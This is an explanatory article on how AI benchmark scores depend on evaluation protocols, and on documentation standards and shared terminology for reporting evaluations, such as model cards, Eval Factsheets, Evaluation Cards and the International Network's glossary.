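# Transparent reporting of AI evaluations: shared terms, documentation standards and their effect on benchmark quality

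## Evaluation reports, documentation standards and baseline quality

An AI evaluation is any procedure that measures what an AI model or system does, can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind involves running a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare models (usage of both terms varies). If one developer reports a score of 80% and another reports 76%, the gap could come from differences between the models or from how each developer ran the test. Published reports often omit the details needed to tell which.

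Since 2018 researchers, and more recently companies and governments, have proposed documentation standards, which are templates, checklists or schemas listing what an author must state about a dataset, a model, a benchmark or an evaluation run. Supporters hope the standards will lead to fuller reports, and many also hope that having to report will improve the evaluations themselves. The evidence for these two effects differs a good deal. Consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency, with a deadline in March 2026.

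### From a set of questions to a headline number

The GPQA-Diamond benchmark has a very simple format, with 198 graduate-level science questions and four possible answers to each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, has described the decisions an evaluator must make to turn those questions into a published score.

The evaluator first chooses which questions, or items, to include. This is trivial for GPQA-Diamond but not for some other benchmarks. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. The SecBench team reports 47,910 questions for its cybersecurity benchmark but has released only 3,000. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) had 661 English SecBench questions on which to score models.

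The prompt, the text that wraps each question, varies between harnesses, the software that feeds tasks to a model and scores its answers. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt templates. One ends by asking the model to think step by step, another requires a last line in a fixed format, and some add a general instruction before the question. The default temperature, a sampling setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, is 0 in one harness, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

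Settings that seem too minor to report can determine the result. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one small model on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and changed only the maximum length of an answer, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token score was low because the limit had cut off 59.2% of the answers, but a reader who didn't know the limit could mistake it for an ordinary score from a mediocre model.

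A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI sent the same GPQA-Diamond questions to the same open models through different hosting companies, and every model it tested scored differently depending on the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host did not pass on the "reasoning effort" setting correctly, so a model performed identically at all three levels of effort.

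The scorer converts a model's answers into scores. It is usually a short program that searches each answer for the model's final letter or number, though some benchmarks use a second language model as the judge. Verma applied three search rules to the same set of GSM8K answers and got accuracies ranging from 54.59% to 90.37%. Evaluators must also decide whether to count an unreadable answer as wrong or exclude it from the total.

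The last item is the number of runs. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and report the average, because a model's answers usually vary between runs. Answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, for reasons such as the way a host groups incoming requests, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

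When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so a lead of 80% to 76% comes to about eight questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly six points either way. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

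All these operational choices together make up the evaluation protocol. Berriche and colleagues write the dependence as a formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here m is the model and S its score. D is the dataset, P the prompt specification, I the procedure for generating answers, E the extraction and scoring, and A the rule that combines marks into one number. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early error carries through to all later steps. In an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, a single choice could move a score by more than 80 points. In the clearest case, the harness for RedSage-Bench stopped generation at the first line break. One model put a line break in its preliminary reasoning, so it stopped before giving an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

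Such cases are extreme. In the same audit, changing the program that extracts answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median shift among the affected models was 1.3 points. Most scores are roughly right and a few are badly wrong, but a reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell which ones are wrong.

The results of AI agent tests can also depend on the scaffold, the code around a model that lets it act as an agent, for example by using tools or retrying. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

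There is little sign that developers choose GPQA protocols that favor their own models. Epoch AI compared first-party results, those that a model's developer reports, with its own third-party results and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. However, GPQA has so few questions that such a comparison can miss a gap of several points. Epoch AI now describes GPQA as clearly saturated, which means that scores no longer separate the strongest models.

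Even a complete description of the protocol does not show what the score means. The construct is the ability or tendency that an evaluation is meant to measure, for example graduate-level scientific reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that construct rather than something else, such as skill at eliminating wrong options. Contamination is a common threat to construct validity. If test items or close copies of them were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling the answers.

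### Where documentation standards came from

The first standards concerned data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) asks researchers to describe why they chose their texts, which variety of a language the texts contain, who produced them and who labelled them. Bender and Friedman were worried about language software built with text from one group of people and then used on another. They followed the example of psychology and medicine, where researchers must give standard information about the people they study. Language researchers had no such practice. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

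A second group, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, circulated a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018 and published the final journal version in 2021. A datasheet answers questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It is meant to give users the information they need to choose a dataset well, and to make creators reflect on what they are doing while they can still change it. To encourage that reflection, Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process.

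In October 2018, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, the data used to test it and its performance, broken down by groups such as age and sex. The card also lists unsuitable uses, an idea that came from the warning labels on food and toys.

Gebru and colleagues based their proposal on an analogy with electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet of operating characteristics and test results. But those datasheets complement international standards that specify the tests. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues observed that machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them. A reporting format is easier to borrow than the testing standards behind it, and a well-organized report can still contain the results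 of a poor test.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) models its proposal on the standard "Nutrition Facts" panel that a 1990 US law required on food, and gathers evidence of that panel's effects. In one survey, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food. In another, five years after the law, about a third had stopped buying some product because of what they read. This is better evidence than most documentation proposals can offer, though much of it is self-reported. Holland and colleagues also note that the research focuses more on consumers than on the food industry. For benchmarks, the more interesting question is about the producers, and whether having to document a benchmark changes how they build it.

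The early proposals included caveats about what documentation can do. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity. Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and they doubt that any format could soon prevent misleading results.

Standards for documenting evaluations came later. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) point out that a model card has room for a score but no structured place to record how the developer obtained it. Their *Eval Factsheets*, from Meta, is a 27-question form for documenting evaluation methods. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the shortcomings of evaluation reporting and proposed a summary format that lists each score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method.

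### Baseline quality

Baseline quality is the quality of the weakest evaluations in common use. A terrible benchmark lowers it only if the benchmark is widely used, for example in product announcements.

The floor, meaning the quality of the worst evaluation, is worth naming separately because readers usually can't tell which evaluation is the worst. It can also change independently of the average. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that five popular evaluations have true quality scores out of ten, and that two different standards are introduced.

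| Evaluation | Before | After a voluntary standard | After a compulsory minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Floor | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Only careful teams adopt the voluntary standard. Two of them notice and fix problems while filling in the form, which raises the average, but the team behind evaluation A never opens the document. The compulsory minimum makes that team report how many answers its length limit cut off. Embarrassed by the number, the team raises the limit. Meanwhile, the best teams lose design time to paperwork, so the floor doubles but the average stays the same. A compulsory rule can also raise the floor without improving any evaluation. If it only drives evaluation A out of use, the floor rises from 2 to 4 and the average from 6 to 7.

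Averages can also hide a weak spot within a single benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) offers benchmark developers a checklist for minimum quality. Its separate scoring system gives up to 15 points on each criterion and treats an average of 10 within a category as reasonably good, so a benchmark can reach that average with full marks on two criteria and zero on a third.

### Four outcomes

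Claims that documentation "works" can refer to any of four outcomes. The weakest is that a document exists, such as a published model card or a benchmark datasheet. The second is reporting completeness, the share of the items required by a standard that the author has supplied. A model card with only three of its nine sections filled in exists but is far from complete. The third is the soundness of the evaluation, including its construct validity. The fourth, and the furthest from the document itself, is the quality of the decisions that people make with the results, such as which model a hospital buys or whether a company releases one.

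Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next. An exemplary report on the RedSage-Bench case would list every setting, including the instruction to stop at a line break. The report would be complete and the result reproducible, since anyone could rerun the evaluation from the report and get the same score within noise. The score would still be wrong by 85.9 points. The best argument for disclosure is that an alert reader might spot the fault in such a report, but only if they know what a stop instruction does. Conversely, a careful team may run a sound evaluation and publish only one line about it. A buyer may also have a sound, fully documented result and still choose the cheaper model.

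Writers on documentation often move from one outcome to another without saying so. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, list better dataset quality, and then better models, among the practical advantages of good documentation. They may well be right, but they give no measurements of either effect.

The kinds of evidence available differ in how much they show about whether documentation improves benchmark quality. Argument can explain why writing things down might change what people do, but can't estimate the size of the effect. Auditors who count the items missing from published reports directly measure whether documentation exists and is complete, but hardly measure soundness at all. Where a conference has made a checklist compulsory, researchers can compare papers from before and after the rule, although other habits changed in the same years.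 Experiments and interviews with people who write or read documentation can help show whether the forms prompt reflection and whether readers understand them. Medicine and biology have trials that randomly assign who must use a reporting checklist, and these isolate cause and effect better than any other method here. However, a trial that measures only how many items authors complete doesn't show whether the underlying research is good, and the findings may not carry over to AI benchmarks. Comparing documentation scores with quality scores across benchmarks can show whether the two are correlated, though careful teams may simply do both well. Legal disclosure duties show what companies publish when they face penalties for withholding information, but they also give companies a reason to word their reports to limit legal risk.

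## Shared terms for models, tests and scores

Almost any documentation standard calls for the name of the model, the name of the test and the score. An author can supply all three and still leave readers unsure what the score measures, because researchers use the same name for different things, or call the same thing by different names. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to different harnesses. Scores for nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

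Agreed terms would clear up confusion over the names of models, benchmarks and metrics. Model and benchmark names mostly need consistent record-keeping, and metric names need only a formula. Agreed terms would hardly help with the names of constructs, such as "reasoning" or "safety", because researchers disagree about what the words mean.

### Names of models and benchmarks

One OpenAI model can appear as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 or OpenAI GPT-4, depending on where its score was published. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) give this example in *EVALUATION CARDS*, which describes a system that gathers published results and displays them in a common format. The suffix 0613 marks a version OpenAI released in June 2023. The plain name gpt-4 is an alias OpenAI can point at a different version later, and "OpenAI GPT-4" could refer to any version.

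If a database treats the three names as three models, it scatters one model's results across unconnected records, but merging the names may mix results from versions that behave differently. Reuel and colleagues use software that maps the variants to one stable identifier and keeps a list of aliases. This works for differences in spelling, but software cannot recover a version number that the original author did not record.

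Even the exact version doesn't fully describe what an evaluator tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's identity conditions from its operational context. The identity conditions include its name, version and architecture, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose). The operational context includes the access method, the settings, any extra tools and the limit on tokens or queries. By this scheme, a chatbot with a search tool and the same chatbot without one are a single system in two contexts, though a company might well sell them as two products.

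Benchmarks also go by several names, such as the title in the original paper, a leaderboard's abbreviation or an identifier with a version number. More seriously, one name can cover several sets of questions. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, has separate sections for subjects such as algebra and geometry, and some are harder than others. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, has separate results by programming language and setup, so a score reported only as "70% on SWE-bench" could refer to any of them.

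### Names of metrics

The simplest confusion about metrics is whether a higher or lower score is better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity metric, where lower is better, but poor on a coding success metric.

Success rates for AI agents are harder to interpret because they depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of completing any task in a benchmark and its attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.8³ = 0.512. Its developer could truthfully report a success rate of 80%, 99% or 51%. The usual labels are pass@1 for success in a single attempt, pass@3 for at least one success in three, and the similar-looking pass^3 for three successes in three.

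Pass@3 suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on three attempts and keep one that works. Pass^3 is a better fit for an agent that issues refunds to customers, because the company can't discard the failed attempts.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Agent A in the table is the one just described. Agent B always completes 75% of the tasks and never completes the rest.

| | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one success in three (pass@3) | Three successes in three (pass^3) |
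|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Agent B | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Most real agents fall between these two patterns, with some tasks they nearly always complete and some they nearly always fail. If attempts at the same task are independent, an agent that averages 80% on single attempts must score between 80% and 99.2% on pass@3, and between 51.2% and 80% on pass^3. Agent A therefore has the widest possible gap between the two scores. Readers can't work out either score from the 80% alone, so authors who care about reliability have to report both separately.

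NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report very different error bars for the same data, depending on which kind they measure. The margin of up to six points on a GPQA-Diamond score of 77% applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the margin reflects only variation between runs and is about one point at most after 32 runs.

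Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, has a similar problem with units. Engineers use it to check how much a model has lost through compression. IBM Research found perplexity scores reported per token, per word and per byte. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text, divides by the number of units and raises e to the result. Take an invented text of 1,000 words, 1,300 tokens and 6,000 bytes, on which a model's total error is 2,600:

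- per token: e^(2,600/1,300) ≈ 7.4
- per word: e^(2,600/1,000) ≈ 13.5
- per byte: e^(2,600/6,000) ≈ 1.5

Lower scores are better, so a reader who saw 7.4 reported for one model and 1.5 for another would probably pick the second, but here both scores come from the same model on the same text.

In all these cases, an agreed name for each formula would remove the ambiguity. Authors would still have to use the names correctly, but nobody would need to settle a scientific question before agreeing on them.

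### Names of constructs

"Reasoning" has at least three uses in documents that try to standardize evaluation terms. Carro and colleagues list mathematical reasoning as a capability that an evaluation might target, and reasoning as a criterion for judging a single answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines "reasoning effort" as the amount of reasoning a model uses on a prompt, which the evaluator can typically adjust. An announcement that a new model has "better reasoning" could therefore mean that it solves more problems, that it argues more clearly, or that it was run with a higher reasoning effort setting.

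NIST observes that claims about a model's capability often don't match what the benchmark measured. For example, a claim may be about mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

"Safety" covers an even wider range. The International Network separates capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from safeguard tests, which look for ways around its protections, and from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in certain ways. A model with no safeguards might be too weak to help anyone build a weapon, while a much stronger model might reliably refuse to help. The weak model would look safer in a capability evaluation, and the strong one in a safeguard test. Their developers could describe both as safe, but a buyer couldn't tell from that word what would happen if someone removed the refusals.

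The usual advice is to define what will be measured before choosing the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes "Define the phenomenon" its first recommendation to benchmark designers. The International Network asks evaluators for a precise operational definition, a list of what the definition leaves out, and separate measurements of any components. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a criterion, such as fluency, with the metric used as a proxy for it. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice.

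A definition written this way helps a reader see what the author intended the benchmark to measure, but a shared vocabulary can't establish construct validity, which is whether the benchmark actually measures it.

### Tracing one score through five levels

Leaderboards and model cards usually present a result as a model, a benchmark and a score. Reuel and colleagues replace the benchmark name with a path through five levels. Their example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH".

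| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share a methodological lineage | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One evaluation with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A subcategory within the benchmark | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule attached to the result | accuracy |

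The path, read from top to bottom, makes a claim about MATH much narrower. Artificial Analysis is a company that compares models across many benchmarks. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH's original test set of 5,000. The score of 0.994 is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced-math part of that sample, as it appears in Artificial Analysis's collection. A benchmark outside any collection has no composite level.

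If another laboratory reported 0.95 for GPT-5 on the full test set, a simple table would show two contradictory scores for "GPT-5 on MATH". Full paths would list the two results separately, so they wouldn't conflict. Reuel and colleagues also attach each warning to a specific combination of model and path, so a missing setting in one result doesn't cast doubt on every result published under the name MATH.

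The path identifies the test but not how someone ran it. The prompt, temperature and answer limit belong in other fields of the record, and "GPT-5" still needs a version and a reasoning-effort setting. The family level is looser than the others because tests can be grouped either by what they measure or by their origin. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is a harder test derived from MMLU, so putting both in one family doesn't establish that they measure the same ability.

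### Glossaries, a schema and a descriptive framework

The most official attempt at common terms is the International Network's guidance for third-party evaluators, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI, the British member of the Network, says in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The Network's guidance ends with definitions of 27 terms. Under these definitions, GPQA-Diamond is an "evaluation" with 198 "test items", one attempt at an item is a "trial", and eight attempts at each item make 1,584 trials. A "testing run" is a set of several evaluations.

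Many researchers would call GPQA-Diamond a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The Network acknowledges this in a footnote and says it chose its own usage for simplicity. It also defines "construct" in two somewhat different ways. In the main text, a measurement construct is the specific concept or capability that an evaluation is meant to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. In the terminology section, a construct is an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A GPQA score comes very close to being the construct under the first definition but is only indirect evidence of it under the second.

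The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark evaluations that has its own glossary. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and asked readers which other terms it should define or the field should standardise. The Network's document cites it as an initial public draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

The two documents differ on at least one term. NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". Both terms refer to experiments to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show under default settings. The difference could matter to a reader because "optimisation" suggests that the evaluator sought the highest possible score, while the Network specifies that elicitation need not aim for the upper limit.

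Other glossaries do not claim to define terms for the whole field. NIST (2025), in a document on its ARIA testing programme, limits its definitions to "the scope of this document". It uses "application" for the thing under test, where most people would say "system" or "model". The AI Alliance, an industry group, states in its *Glossary of Terms* that some entries are industry standards and others are not. For a pilot programme to speed up the drafting of AI standards, NIST offered four topics, including concepts and terms for the structure of AI systems and the people involved in them. After hearing from the community, it chose testing and documentation as the first two.

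*Every Eval Ever* is a schema, or fixed layout for data, with a public database of results in that layout. Each record has blocks for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional file holds the individual questions and answers. Every score comes with its direction, type and range, so software can determine whether 0.31 is a good score. If an author didn't report a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. Batzner and colleagues consulted about 150 people on the design and wrote converters for three popular harnesses, so evaluators can contribute without learning the schema's vocabulary. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats.

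Its software checks every record for required fields and correct data types before accepting it, which a glossary can't do. But the software doesn't check whether the entries are true, so a record that wrongly marks a toxicity score as "higher is better" would still pass.

Carro and colleagues aim to describe existing practice without imposing a new taxonomy. Their framework organizes existing terms around the parts of an evaluation, such as the task, the system under test and the measurement. They do prescribe some usage, however. Other writers often use "annotator" both for someone who labels the test questions in advance and for someone who judges a model's answers afterwards. Carro and colleagues use "annotator" only for the first role and call the person or AI system in the second role an "evaluator".

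That puts them at odds with the other two projects, as a comparison of three entries shows.

| Entry | International Network | Reuel and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of questions with a scoring rule | "Evaluation" | "Benchmark" | "Benchmark", whose test dataset includes the desired answers |
| "Evaluator" | The organisation or person running the tests | The party that ran the evaluation | The person or AI system that judges a model's outputs |
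| "Metric" | No entry; "scoring settings" determine how items are scored | The scoring rule attached to a result | A mathematical function that quantifies one criterion |

All three separate the questions from the method of scoring them, and their definitions of "metric" are similar enough that few readers would misread the term. "Evaluator" is easier to misread. An "independent evaluator" could be an outside organisation that ran the test, or another company's model that the developer used as the judge in a test it ran itself.

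"Open-ended" also has two definitions. The International Network uses it for evaluations with many possible correct responses, while Carro and colleagues use it for tasks in which the system must produce its own answer instead of choosing from a list. A GSM8K problem, where the model writes out its working and arrives at a single correct number, is open-ended only by the second definition.

### The case against fixing the terms

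One objection to official definitions is that they could freeze a science that is still changing. The International Network left agent evaluations out of its first guidance because they raise extra methodological problems, and AISI reports that its next round of work will focus particularly on agents. Shared terms are most needed in this area, but they are also least stable there. At NIST, even the name of the field is changing, so a glossary fixed in January 2026 would have needed amending before the end of the year. On 24 November 2026 the agency requested comments on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", which is now a topic heading on NIST's website. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help.

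A more serious worry is that a definition can hide a real disagreement. If a standards body defined mathematical reasoning as accuracy on problems like those in MATH, reports would immediately look more comparable. But the definition would also rule out, without any evidence, the view that reasoning requires a valid proof or success on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Defenders of a shared schema can reply that it lets people record differences without first resolving them. *Every Eval Ever* keeps both LLaMA scores on MMLU as valid records and shows that they came from different harnesses. Contributors can't quietly overwrite a result they dislike, and corrections are recorded. Batzner and colleagues also chose not to define when two runs count as the same evaluation, because listing the settings that had to match would have meant deciding in advance which ones matter. Instead, they give every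 run its own identifier and leave that judgement to whoever analyses the data. They can add fields for new kinds of test in a new version without rewriting old records.

This is a good answer for settings and metrics, but it postpones some decisions. Anyone who wants to rank models must eventually decide which records belong together, as Reuel and colleagues do when they map gpt-4 and its variants to stable identifiers. The schema also favours current reporting practice. An item got its own field only if it already appeared in at least one evaluation framework or published result, and if most contributors considered it necessary and expected that others could report it in future. A setting that nobody yet reported would not have qualified, even if it later proved important. Items that did not qualify went into a general field for extra details or were left out.

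The reply is weaker for constructs. If one team enters "reasoning" for a test of arithmetic word problems and another enters it for a test of legal argument, software that compares the labels will find a match. If each team added a written definition, a person who read both would see the difference, but a program would find it much harder to detect across thousands of benchmarks.

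## What the documentation formats ask for

Agreed terms help little if authors leave out the facts the terms refer to. Five recent formats list the facts to include, and they differ mainly in what a single record describes. Their names are easy to confuse. EvalCards and Evaluation Cards are separate projects, and the sample records for Eval Factsheets are headed "Evaluation card".

| Format | One record describes | Who fills it in | Main omission |
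|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark | Its authors, who can start from a machine-written draft | How anyone ran it on a given model |
| Eval Factsheets | An evaluation method | Its creators | Any particular model's results |
| EvalCards | One model's results | The model's developer | Sampling settings, number of runs, uncertainty |
| Audit Cards | An audit | The auditor | Benchmark design, data from individual runs |
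| Evaluation Cards | A score, linked to its benchmark, run and model | Mostly software | Anything nobody has published |

### Forms for benchmarks, methods and models

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template of 30 fields in six sections: basic details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal considerations. Some fields identify the benchmark, while others help readers interpret it, such as an explanation of what different score ranges mean and a list of uses that would misrepresent the results. Authors can skip sections that don't apply.

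One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests how readily a model continues a prompt with toxic text. Its card lists 100,000 prompts with toxicity scores from Perspective API, an automatic classifier. It also includes a warning that the classifier may get some texts wrong, which is useful to anyone comparing two low toxicity scores. The "Out-of-Scope Uses" entry is less helpful. It is a warning against using generated text without review, which is sensible advice about deploying a model but doesn't identify a misuse of the benchmark.

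A shared layout also makes it easier to see which topics lack benchmarks. When Sokol and colleagues mapped more than 130 benchmarks to published lists of AI risks, they found many on bias and few on risks such as the effect on jobs. However, a BenchmarkCard needn't include prompts or settings, and it never describes a particular laboratory's run, so the card for GSM8K would be the same whether an evaluator limited answers to eight tokens or 1,024.

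Eval Factsheets, Meta's 27-question form, go further into how an evaluation works. Bordes and colleagues based the questions on an analysis of hundreds of existing evaluations and arranged them in five sections:

- **Basic information:** who made the evaluation, when, and for what purpose.
- **What it evaluates:** the capabilities and properties under test, and the types of input and output.
- **How it is structured:** the source of the questions and reference answers, the size, and whether the questions change over time.
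- **How it works:** the judge, the steps of the protocol, the access to the model that it requires, and any hidden test set.
- **Quality and reliability:** validation, baselines, robustness checks and known limitations.

Some items are mandatory and others are recommended. The mandatory items mostly cover what someone would need to reproduce the evaluation, so authors with little time can skip the others.

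The questions about the judge are particularly useful when the judge is another language model. Bordes and colleagues ask for its name, prompt and temperature, and for its measured agreement with people or other judges. In their example for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, they report that the judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences 80% of the time.

Several model cards can refer to a single factsheet, so developers don't each have to describe the same test. But a factsheet describes the protocol that the test's designers intended. Epoch AI found four prompts in use for GPQA-Diamond, and a reader couldn't learn from a factsheet which of them had produced a given score.

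In Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards format, each model has a card with its input and output types, the languages tested, its capability and safety results, any third-party risk assessments, and footnotes. Each result has a benchmark, a metric and a score in one of two columns. One column is for "zero-shot" results, where the prompt contains no worked examples, and the other is for alternative prompting.

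Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents. The card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 has 13 capability scores but no metric for any of them. They couldn't find out how Google had prompted the model, so they put all 13 scores in the alternative prompting column. A reader would reasonably conclude that Google hadn't used zero-shot prompts, but nobody outside the company knew whether it had. A "not reported" option would have avoided this.

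A card in the preliminary format has no dedicated place for the temperature, the answer limit, the number of runs or a confidence interval. Dhar and colleagues do ask for a way to dispute results, which the other forms mostly neglect. They want developers to name the team that responds to challenges, publish deadlines and correct confirmed errors. They say the format's usefulness still needs testing.

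Reuel and colleagues compare existing formats and class Audit Cards, which document audits, as a partial reporting framework with no schema for run data and no benchmark metadata.

### A combined record

Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to join these separate kinds of information. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The framework covers an evaluation from its design to its later maintenance, but it has fields only for items likely to appear in published documents. They argue that fields nobody could fill from public sources would discourage people from using the format. They left pilot runs and commitments made before testing to other systems, such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they begin.

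This is practical, but it leaves out important earlier attempts. If an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports the best score, a record of the winning prompt would look complete even though it omits the other nine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators who refine a protocol as they go document what they changed in every iteration, why they changed it, and how the change affected the results.

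Software fills in most of an Evaluation Card. It takes settings and scores from the *Every Eval Ever* database, model details such as release dates from public catalogues, and benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to turn papers and web pages into BenchmarkCards, then checks the cards for factual consistency.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group of more than 500 people behind the project, has a rule against estimating missing scores, so if a developer did not publish a score, the cell stays empty. When a developer and an outside evaluator both report a result, the site shows the two side by side and never merges them.

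Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings by name, while the summary view describes them in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." In its guide for policy readers, the coalition says to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact".

### The four signals

Each card has four automatic signals about the evidence behind a score. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks, and they state a limit for each signal.

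| Signal | Question | Required information | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun this? | Temperature and maximum answer length; for agents, also the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits | Ignores random seeds, hardware and other sources of variation between runs |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's record has content? | 28 fields, giving a score from 0 to 1 | Measures adequacy, not rigour |
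| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what risks does the benchmark carry? | The evaluator's relationship to the developer; risk labels from Auto-BenchmarkCards | Evaluators describe their own relationship; risk labels may be missing |
| Comparability | Do different setups or reporters get similar scores? | At least two reports of the same result, with their settings | Uses a 5% threshold for every benchmark and ignores sampling variation |

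The reproducibility signal is easy to pass. A question-and-answer result passes if it reports a temperature and a maximum length, even if the prompt and the scoring rule are missing. Two results could both pass and still differ by almost 36 points, as Verma's GSM8K scores did under different search rules. The project's website now lists more settings for developers to disclose for this signal, including the reasoning budget, the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts.

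The fixed threshold for comparability can flag noise and miss real differences because it doesn't account for the number of questions. On a 50-question benchmark, a six-point gap between two reports is only three questions and could easily be noise, but the software would flag it. On a 10,000-question benchmark, chance would almost never produce a three-point gap, yet the software would not flag it.

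A result can also be reproducible when its documentation is incomplete. It might come with every setting needed for a rerun, while the benchmark's record omits the definition of the construct, the intended uses and the known limitations. A hospital manager would then have little idea what to conclude from the result, even though an engineer could repeat the test.

### What two governments recommend

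ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, sets out a minimum list for any kind of evaluation. Evaluators should disclose:

1. the intent of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform;
2. the method, including what they measured and how;
3. the model or system they tested, and its settings;
4. the uncertainty in the results and the limits on interpreting them;
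5. any conflicts of interest.

The list is shorter than the forms but in places more demanding. Evaluators should explain why they chose a metric, not just name it, and say how far people checked the automatic scoring. They should also say when the questions were written, because answers can go out of date, as with ISED's example, "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" The benchmark forms barely cover conflicts of interest. Evaluation Cards record only whether the evaluator is the developer, an outside party or a collaborator, so an outside evaluator paid by the developer could still appear as "third-party".

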